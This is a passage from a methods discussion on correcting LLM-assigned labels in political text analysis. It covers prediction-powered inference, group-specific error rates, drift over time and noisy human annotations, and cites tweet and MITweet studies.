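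Pournaki and Olbrich (2026), in *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X*, used the open model Qwen3 32B to label more than 17 million German tweets by whether they treat an opponent as an enemy, merely criticize one, or do neither. The model's macro-F1 was 70. They also hand-labeled 1,000 random tweets and used prediction-powered inference to estimate all the shares they report. They found that about a third of the tweets antagonize someone, and that right-leaning users do so more than left-leaning ones. For a share of one third, 1,000 hand labels alone would give a margin of error of about 3 points, so the model added little to the overall estimate. Its labels are more useful for breaking the results down by topic, period or political camp, where each group contains few hand-labeled tweets.

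### Errors that differ between groups

A correction estimated for a whole collection can create false differences between groups within it. Suppose a collection has the same number of tweets from each of two parties, and 40 percent of each party's tweets are Left. The model correctly labels 95 percent of each party's Left tweets, but it also assigns the Left label to 90 percent of the first party's remaining tweets and 70 percent of the second's. The overall f is 80 percent, as before.

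| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of Left | 40% | 40% |
| Model's share of Left | 92% | 80% |
| Error-rate formula with overall rates | 80% | 0% |
| Prediction-powered inference with the overall gap | 46% | 34% |

Estimating the correction separately for each party solves the problem but requires more hand labels. Design-based supervised learning corrects each text separately, so it can also handle differences between the parties, but only if the random sample includes enough texts from both.

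Such differences are likely in political text. Chatterjee found that a positive tone toward the White House, or toward defense and security, was associated with a more left-leaning label from Llama 3.3 but a more right-leaning one from the other sources of labels. On MITweet, a researcher would want a separate correction for each facet. At 200 hand labels for each of the twelve facets, that would take 2,400 labels. Three of the facets have fewer than 200 labels in the entire dataset, so it would be simpler to hand-label everything for those.

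Errors can also change over time, as new topics and slang appear. Egami and colleagues assume that the whole collection is available before hand-labeling begins, and Gligorić and colleagues warn against using their method when the texts change over time. Researchers therefore can't safely use hand labels from one election to correct the totals for the next. As with label priors, a new prompt or model requires a new estimate, though researchers can reuse the hand labels if the texts are the same.

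### Whose total the correction recovers

All these methods treat the hand labels as correct. When Pournaki and Olbrich labeled their 1,000 tweets independently, they disagreed on 256 and settled them by discussion. Larger projects often can't review every label. For this situation, Chew and Williams (2026) add a second correction in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Ordinary annotators label a random sample, and experts review a random part of it. The method uses the expert labels to correct the annotators' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations and a test on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10 to 17 percent compared with using only the expert-reviewed labels.

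Chew and Williams define the target as the label that the review procedure would assign, not an independent truth. The corrected total for political leaning therefore depends on the annotators' definitions. On MITweet, even a perfectly corrected total would still reflect the dataset's unusual definitions of Left and Right on Personal Right and Military Force.
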